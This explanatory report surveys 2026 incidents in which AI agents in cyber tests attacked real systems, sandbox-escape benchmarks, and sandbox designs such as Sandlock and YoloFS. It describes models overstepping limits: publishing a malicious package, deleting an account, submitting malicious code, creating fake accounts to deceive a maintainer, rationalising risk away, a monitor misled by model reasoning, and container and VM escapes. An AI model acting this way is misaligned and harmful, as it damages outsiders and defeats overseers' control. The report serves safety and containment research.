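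The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text (the flag). In a complete simulation, these attacks harm nobody. If one channel leads outside the simulation, the same commands can hit a stranger's computer, while almost everything else the agent has seen fits the claim that nothing is real. Test designers also try to make their fictional networks look realistic, so a genuine login page is weaker evidence of a real company than it would be elsewhere.

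### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | How it came to act outside | Effect outside | How the run ended |
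|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave it internet access | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
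| Internal research model | The test system shut down its target after 24 hours, so it searched elsewhere | It entered one company's system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable and could not end the task | It gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's information | It used up its budget of text |

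The endings and effects listed for Opus 4.7 come from the most aggressive of its four runs. Mythos 5's package stayed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the Opus 4.6 case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

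### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had arguably been reasonable to believe what the prompt told them. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had concluded that the conduct was misaligned and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

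The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly taken about 1% of them as probably real. It also treated the correct date, in 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged.

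Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet made it more likely to say the target might be real, with the share rising from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

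When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model retracted this in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2%, although it had received no new information.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise. A record showing that the business was years old hardly changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. An operator's note forbidding access reduced the share to zero.

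The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first looked. Anthropic cited it as a hopeful sign in July, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic gave the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In these four cases, it found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. It still judged the behavior misaligned because a model that is willing to harm outsiders to finish a task can be misaligned without any of those.

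Two other developers reported similar incidents. Meta published a notice in August about a misconfigured outside test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and Google said in September that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites these incidents as evidence that the problem extends beyond one company's models.

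### A test with the internet on deliberately

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, report on an incident in AISI's own tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. The target network was simulated, but AISI had deliberately given the models access to the live internet and had not told them to avoid it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses such permissive conditions to find out what models can do.

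AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs of two challenges, according to a passage of its technical report that the blogger Willison quotes. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to mislead other people's AI coding assistants. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

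Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic judged this conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Dishonesty is a more serious charge than Anthropic made over its own four incidents, and the fake accounts are a good reason for it because they were meant to deceive a person.

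### Telling the model that the target was real

AISI replayed the worst run to find out whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. During a long run, software periodically replaces the model's working record with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued from that summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

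The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

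"Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The model continued in all 25 replays, so the true rate for this situation is very likely above 86%. But every replay started from a run in which the model had already spent a long time on the attack, so the result provides little evidence about how often it would begin one.

Anthropic's replays suggest that this history matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since then.

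Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. AISI identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

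### Do newer models behave better?

AISI and Anthropic each built simulated exercises to compare models from the start of an attack. AISI measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic measured how often a model did anything severely harmful, including faking an identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
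|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Not reported |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and partly because the program running its exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. In both sets of figures, Mythos 5 did worst and Anthropic's later models did much better.

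According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about why. One explanation is better training. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had dropped some training tasks that were impossible by design and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

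The other explanation is that newer models recognize that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of alignment in only 2% of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic's later models raised it much more often. Anthropic's training comparison is good evidence that training matters, because both versions came from the same partly trained model. But the comparison also used simulated scenarios, so it can't establish how either version would behave on a real network.

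A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it thinks the target is fake, as it is in these exercises. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

### The environment or the model?

There is a good case for blaming the environment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar draws the same lessons from those incidents as from OpenAI's break-in, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker. AISI's exercises were also misconfigured so that they had no apparent solution, and according to Cyber Daily, AISI said this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI had not forbidden the models to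 deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

That explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did once they had evidence of where they were. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. Mythos 5 continued the attack in replays where AISI had corrected the false information. Other models given the same edited summary behaved differently, and Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the environment can't be the whole explanation.

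Both readings can be right, because harm requires an open channel and a model that uses it:

P(harm) = P(channel is live) × P(model attacks | channel is live).

Sealing the network makes the whole product zero, whatever the model does. Better training reduces only the second factor, which is hard to measure. The incidents prove that it is above zero, but a rate can't be estimated from seven runs by four models on different tasks. Replays can show which information changes a model's behaviour, but only from a point someone else has chosen. Exercises run from the start do yield rates, but these estimate P(model attacks | channel is simulated), which may differ from the second factor.

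### Why the model's belief can't be part of the boundary

A safeguard that relies on a model to notice when its surroundings are real and stop would fail most often when it was needed. In a testing programme, nearly every run is a simulation, so a model that always assumes it is in one will nearly always be right. It will be wrong in the runs with a live channel, which are the only runs where there is anything for the sandbox boundary to stop.

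Many of Claude's training tasks use mock websites, and Anthropic suspects that its models therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, even during real internal use, one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time.

Even a correct belief about its surroundings would not be enough, since Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and still continue the attack. A model's belief also meets none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and anyone who can put text in front of the model may be able to change that belief.

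The belief can also mislead a separate monitor. Anthropic tested one of its offline AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Accurate prompts, a clear statement of scope and a working way to give up all seem to reduce attempts, and they take little effort. But testers can check, without asking the model, whether a packet can leave the network. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a test if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

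## How well do sandboxes hold when AI agents are set to escape them?

The models in Anthropic's tests reached real systems through a connection that was already open, so those incidents provide little evidence about how well a closed sandbox holds. To find out, researchers have begun telling agents to escape and counting how often they succeed. Few such trials exist. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, and at least one of them tests whether models will write or run risky code rather than whether they can escape.

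### A container inside a virtual machine

AISI and the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes its 18 scenarios in detail. Each scenario is a container with a planted weakness. The agent gets a shell inside the container and has to read a secret text stored outside it. The agent is told to get out, but not which weakness the container has.

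An agent that escaped from an ordinary container could damage the tester's machine. Each test container therefore runs inside a VM, so an agent that gets out of the container is still inside the VM. The secret text is in the VM's files, not on the real host.

Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the container runtime or its settings, and six involve the kernel. All were publicly known, and they include Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the runc flaws from 2019 and 2024. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty, and two others largely agreed with the ratings.

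| Difficulty | Estimated time for an expert | Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 minutes | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | About 10 to 30 minutes | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 40% |
| 4 | 30 minutes to about an hour | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 to 2 hours | 3 | 0% |

The two 100% figures follow from the others. Each model made 90 attempts, five at each scenario. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of them, or 44. Of those successes, 14 were at level 3 and none were at the top two levels, so the other 30 must come from the 30 attempts at levels 1 and 2.

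Eight of the 18 scenarios involve only a bad setting or an excessive permission, and the other ten involve a software flaw. By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.5 escaped in at least 75% of its attempts on the scenarios without a software flaw and at most 28% of its attempts on those with one.

The first round covered nine models. GPT-5 did about as well as Opus 4.5, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, about half the rate of the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but it may also have been unwilling. GPT-5.2 refused four scenarios at the outset, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget. A low score on this benchmark can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability.

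### Newer models

Claude Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had become unresponsive during the attempt. If each model made 90 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 64–67%.

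The newer models also had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 40 times the budget in the first round. Success rates in the first round rose steadily as the budget grew, so the larger budget probably explains part of the improvement. The paper also gives two figures for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. The second would match solving ten of 18 scenarios at least once, the measure on which Mythos Preview reached 100%.

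Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and cut off the agent's access. But a crash also ends an attempt that might have succeeded, so the test no longer shows how capable the strongest models are. AISI keeps a second set of scenarios private, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

### Planted weaknesses and sound containers

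Every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench has a way out, because the developers put one there and checked that it worked. The benchmark measures how often a model finds and uses it. It can't show how often a model would escape from an up-to-date, carefully configured container, or how many containers in use have mistakes like the planted ones. Its results mean that an operator who makes one of the simpler mistakes can't count on a capable agent overlooking it.

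In a later test, the security company Escape told four models to get out of eleven containers, nine with a faulty setting and two properly secured for comparison, one of the two with gVisor. Arnaud Fanthomme of Escape reported the results in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the eight easiest containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five. None of the models escaped from the two secured containers.

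This is encouraging, but only about 12 of the 63 runs seem to have used the secured containers. If the true escape rate were 20%, 12 independent runs would still have a 7% chance of producing no escapes.

Each attempt also had a budget of $2, which is enough to try known weaknesses but not to search for new ones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports a run in which the company's automated system confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. Many of those flaws may be unusable from inside a restricted container, but a well-funded agent can evidently find kernel flaws that nobody planted.

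Vendors have started to use SandboxEscapeBench in their marketing. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that its own product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks outright and gives an escape rate of zero for a "properly configured deployment". One of the other two attacks involved a host folder that the operator had wrongly shared with the container. Edera excludes that case from its rate as a configuration error, but such errors are among the main things SandboxEscapeBench tests.

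### An ordinary VM in three states of repair

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested the stronger boundary, a virtual machine (VM). In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes telling GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape a VM on Dinaburg's Linux machine and read a file on the host. After each success, Dinaburg updated the machine and let the model try again.

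| State of the host | Outcome | Flaws the model used |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel missing a recent fix | The host crashed | Already public |
| All of Debian 12's updates installed | Escape | Public, but not yet fixed in Debian 12 |
| VM software rebuilt from the newest source code, without unneeded features | Escape | Three unknown, and one fixed in Linux but not in Debian 12's kernel |

Dinaburg counts three escapes. The first attempt crashed the host without reaching the file, so it would count as a failure under AISI's rules, though Dinaburg had no doubt it would have worked after some revision. Even in its last state, the host's kernel lacked one existing fix. Installing that fix would have broken this chain of flaws, but the model might have found another.

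The trial involved one machine, one operator and one model, so it can't establish how often such an agent would succeed. Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it access to the VM from there, which made cheating possible. Some of the processor's protections had also been turned off by Dinaburg, and the model tried to exploit this but found that route too unreliable.

The German news site KIberblick's *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (2026) ("The VM doesn't stop the agent") adds that the model ran with reduced safeguards and explicit orders to escape, and worked for about 12 hours with nobody stepping in. Dinaburg mainly restarted the machine when the agent crashed it. On a monitored server, the first crash might have ended the attempt. But Debian 12 is widely used, and the agent exploited real flaws in a normally maintained machine.

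In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes of such containment, "It won't work." That claim is too broad for evidence from one machine, but a single escape is enough to disprove a guarantee, and many people had treated an ordinary VM as nearly that.

The model did not escape from Firecracker, the smaller kind of VM that Vercel uses. The newsletter tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs* calls it the only environment in the trial that held. But the model still locked up the whole host through flaws in the kernel's virtualization code, according to Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*. Edera sells a competing product and has reason to stress this, but a locked host stops every VM on it, which matters to anyone who runs many customers' VMs on one machine.

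One failed attempt doesn't prove Firecracker is secure. PwnEscape, disclosed in October, worked from inside Firecracker VMs, and Firecracker has also had flaws of its own. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747 Detail* describes one that let an administrator in the guest crash the VM's software or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it.

### Why the test environment must be harder to break than the target

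An agent that is good at finding flaws may find them in the test as well as in the software it is supposed to attack, and breaking the test may be the easiest way to get a high score. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that "the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target being tested."

They illustrate this with an imaginary benchmark in which agents must find flaws in programs and the answers are stored on the host, outside the agents' containers. One agent escapes its container, reads the answers and gets a perfect score without analysing any programs.

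A leak can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A can solve 30 of 100 tasks honestly and agent B can solve 50. If A finds the answers to half of the 70 tasks it can't solve, it scores 65 and wrongly appears better than B. A has also accessed a machine it was never meant to reach. OpenAI's agents caused both problems when they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test.

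Weak environments can lower scores too. Mythos Preview's 14 crashes count as failures, whatever it might have managed in a sturdier sandbox.

During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unplanned ways to reach the secret text. Two used default login credentials that the developers had left on the VM, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. If these routes had stayed open, a model could have earned credit for a difficult kernel attack by logging in with a well-known password. The developers closed them and read through successful runs to look for others.

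The requirement is especially hard to meet when the target is a sandbox, because the outer sandbox has to be stronger than the one being tested. AISI's developers put a VM around a container, which was sensible in March. But testers can run the benchmark inside QEMU, the VM software that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from in August. Testing a model that capable may require a stronger outer layer than an ordinary VM.

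Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, a model's trained reluctance to misbehave, from outer ones, such as hardware isolation and storing answers where the agent can't reach them. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and that this makes little sense when a test asks the model to think like an attacker.

No environment is unbreakable, so one proposal is to measure how much it costs to break one. A tester could order an agent to cheat and treat the environment as secure enough if the agent still fails after spending, say, $10,000. That is about eight times OpenAI's average cost per kernel flaw, so a container that relies on the host's kernel might not pass.

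Another suggestion is to hide random values where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one of them appears in an agent's output, the tester can discard the score. This catches an agent only after it has escaped the sandbox, and only if it repeats one of the values.

### Broken boundaries and open channels

The agents in these trials were told to escape, which agents doing ordinary work normally aren't. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which models get routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this rate by up to 96%. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower, though not zero.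 *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model tried to get past its network limits after its permitted route stopped working.

In most published incidents with a known cause, the agents used a channel that was already open.

| Case | Channel already open | Boundary broken to get out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | The test host's container manager | None |
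| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | The internet | None |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | The internet, on purpose | None |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The package service | Flaws in that service |

Marchand and colleagues cite the o1 case from OpenAI's report on the model. A wrong setting let o1 control the test host's containers and read protected files. The Hugging Face case belongs in both columns.

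A news story from July, *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), reports that a model at the Chinese company Alibaba connected to an outside server without authorization and tried to mine cryptocurrency. The story does not explain whether anything should have blocked the connection, so the case is hard to classify.

The table lists six incidents with open channels and one mixed case, but this ratio is not reliable. Counting runs instead of incidents would change it, since one of Anthropic's incidents covers four runs and OpenAI's involved many agents. Companies also choose what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and nobody knows how many similar cases other developers have missed. The trials can't provide a reliable ratio either, because their designers choose which weaknesses to include, such as the eight bad settings and ten software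 flaws that AISI's developers picked for SandboxEscapeBench.

Calculating an escape rate also requires counting the runs in which escape was possible. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That total presumably includes many runs with no live connection. Every run in AISI's test had a live connection, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its runs.

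## Which designs make isolation more even, and what do they cost?

In most of the published incidents, the agent used a channel that was already open. A stronger container or VM would have prevented few of them, because those sandboxes needed limits on more channels. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a VM sandbox for coding agents on the Mac, points out that a VM strengthens the boundary with the host but by itself does nothing for the boundary with the network.

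### Design choices that cover more channels

Saltzer and Schroeder advised listing what a program may do instead of what it may not, and data now supports this advice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to look for ways around lists of forbidden commands and tests each bypass in a sandbox. Of the 1,709 lists from GitHub that it tested, between 69.0% and 98.6% failed, depending on the kind of bypass. A rule about the file itself, by contrast, applies whichever program tries to access it.

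The policy also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. In the sandbox described in *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the host's kernel enforces the network rules, so an agent that became administrator inside the VM could not switch them off. *Flowsh* (2026) gives each shell command no network connection, only a socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore can't connect, whereas a weaker design would let it connect directly. The same policy blocks communication with programs on the host and clears inherited environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Any process the command starts inherits these limits.

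Keeping credentials out of the sandbox reduces what a successful attack can take. In Cowork, Anthropic leaves the user's passwords and keys on the host and gives the VM a token with narrower permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login. This doesn't stop an attacker from bringing a key into the VM, which is why Cowork also needed its credential-checking proxy.

Cowork can mount a shared folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion, and company administrators can limit which folders employees share. Anthropic warns that the software must follow any links in a path before checking the path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. *Steerability via constraints* describes a stricter setup that mounts the whole repository read-only and gives the agent a clone to work on, with no way to write back to the original. Like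 Docker's clone mode, this protects the original from changes but leaves it readable.

Helper programs are the hardest to cover. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex makes the folders for Git's data and agent settings read-only, even inside a writable workspace. This protects the files most likely to run as code, but only if they have the expected names, and Cursor's rule had the same weakness. A more general solution is to run the helper under the agent's own policy. *Flowsh* does this for programs the agent starts, but it can't cover a language server that the user's editor starts.

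### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines individual commands on Linux without needing administrator privileges, a container or a VM. The kernel enforces every rule that the user can set before the program starts, and a supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the program requests while running.

Each command starts in the same order:

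1. Sandlock creates a new process and holds it before it can run any of the agent's code.
2. The process restricts itself through Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which paths it may read or write, which network ports it may use and which other processes it may signal. Landlock refuses access to any path the policy doesn't list.
3. A system-call filter rejects some further requests outright and sends others to the supervisor.
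4. When the supervisor is ready, the agent's program begins.

If the kernel is too old to support all these rules, Sandlock refuses to run, unlike Claude Code's sandbox by default.

The supervisor has to prevent a program from changing a request between the check and its use, the flaw that defeated Janus. Suppose a program asks to connect to a permitted server. The server's address is in the program's memory, where another part of the program could replace it after the check. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself, so the kernel never rereads the program's version.

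That method doesn't work when one program starts another, because the kernel must read the new program's arguments from the original memory. Sandlock therefore pauses every process and thread that could alter that memory, then reads the arguments. If it can't pause them, it refuses the request. It avoids the problem for file permissions by leaving them to Landlock's fixed rules.

The application that runs the agent can also tighten the policy during a run. For example, it might allow network access while packages install and remove it when the tests begin. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a hint about what the agent is doing, since the agent can rename programs, so containment depends on the limits on files and connections.

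Sandlock can send a program's writes to a separate layer, much as an overlay does. The user can then commit them, discard them or keep them for inspection. Sandlock can also run a task in stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without a network connection and pass its output to another that has a connection but can't open the private files. Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between them, so the split helps only if the first stage's output is safe to release.

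Sandlock's overhead is small. It adds about 5 milliseconds to starting a command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. For 1,000 short commands, Sandlock would add about 5 seconds, and starting a new Docker container for each would take more than four minutes in total. An agent that keeps one container open for the session would avoid most of Docker's delay. A supervised network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible compared with the time a call to an AI model takes.

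Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden operations, and all ten came out as intended. This shows that the rules work in ordinary use, but nobody was trying to break them. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels (such as timing) and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources from their scope, and they recommend a small VM when hostile customers share a machine. Users can't permit a whole family of site names with a wildcard. Rules about individual requests to an encrypted site work only if the program accepts a certificate from the sandbox.

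### YoloFS: holding changes for review

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing any effect. Among the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. The harm reached outside the project in 42%. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, and the user could not recover in 40% of those that recorded whether recovery was possible.

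People are more likely to publish a disaster than a minor mistake, so these percentages don't measure how often agents misuse files. The reports are better evidence of how protections fail. In 41 of them, a sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some blocked tests and builds, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Others left the agent free to delete the project files it had been given.

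YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the whole disk, so it covers more than AgentFS, which protects only the project folder. It holds every change in a separate store until the user commits it, and the agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files that command changed, and the agent can restore an earlier state.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS handles reads differently. When a program tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user about that path. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save an answer as a rule and change it later, even while the agent is working. Landlock, by contrast, can only add restrictions to a running program.

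Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the remaining three, the agent mistook the damage for normal behaviour. One setup script replaced the project's settings, and the agent judged the result safe. The originals were intact because the changes were still waiting for review, so Zhong and colleagues count all 11 as successes. But no person reviewed the changes in this test, and a hurried user might accept the same explanation the agent did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot.

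The other test used 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS, asking the user an average of 0.4 questions per task, and 98% without it, asking 0.9. Codex, using its own sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 questions. A program answered yes to every question, so the test measured how often each system interrupts users but not how well users decide.

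On a realistic job of building and editing the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

Holding changes back also delays the problem of helper programs. Until the user commits, an editor running outside YoloFS still reads the original files, so it can't run a build script the agent has altered. After the commit, the protection depends on how carefully the user reviewed the changes.

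### Channels that neither system covers

| Channel | Sandlock | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files | Limited by path; can be held for review | Held for review |
| Reading files | Refused unless listed | Governed by path; can ask the user |
| Network destinations | Limited to a list | Not covered |
| Effects of a permitted network request | Can't be undone | Can't be undone |
| Flaws in the host's kernel | Not covered | Not covered |
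| Side channels | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host programs that run committed files | Not covered | Not covered |

Using both would still leave the last four rows open. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user commits, as Sandlock already does with file changes. That could work for posting a message, but it would be less useful for downloading a package, because the program needs the reply before it can continue.

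### Research on separate parts

Sandlock combines isolation, access rules and protection against timing flaws, but researchers have mostly studied these separately. The *Balkanization* survey sorted 39 papers into 17 categories, including five papers on isolation, six on access control and two on timing flaws. None of the isolation or access-control papers compared the two approaches on a shared test, so an operator can't tell from them whether a permission system would stop the same attacks as a VM.

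The survey found a similar gap between the papers on timing flaws and those on tool servers. Neither group cites the other, although a file that changes after a program checks it poses much the same problem as a tool that changes after a user approves it.

This picture is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey's documented check compared each entry with the paper's abstract page, which can catch a wrong title or author but can't establish which comparisons the paper contains. For example, the survey rejected a breakdown of the YoloFS reports because the abstract didn't include one, although the full published paper classifies the reports by cause in detail. The survey's list also omits Sandlock, which came out two months before the survey.

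A smaller problem is that one passage credits ShellSieve's failure rates partly to YoloFS, which did not measure them. The survey also reports that its checks caught two errors, but its main text and appendix describe different ones. None of this proves that the missing comparisons exist, but it does mean that "nobody has compared them" should be read as "a search of 39 papers found no comparison".

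### What tighter limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restricting several channels at once affects models' success rates and cost per task. They work at Accomplish AI, the company that disclosed SharedRoot. They gave 12 models 89 programming tasks, three times each, first with administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. The strictest setting limited the network to a fixed list, made most of the disk read-only and removed the administrator rights. Under that setting, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

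An intermediate setting removed only the administrator rights. For the two models with published figures at each step, this change accounted for most of the drop in success.

| | Open | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks solved | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cost of all 89 tasks | $13 | $14 | $15 |
| Grok 4.5, tasks solved | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
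| Grok 4.5, cost of all 89 tasks | $46 | $82 | $123 |

Limiting files and the network as well made little further difference to success, though Grok spent much more to achieve it. With three attempts per task, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The agents learned of the restrictions only through failed commands, so telling them in advance might reduce waste.

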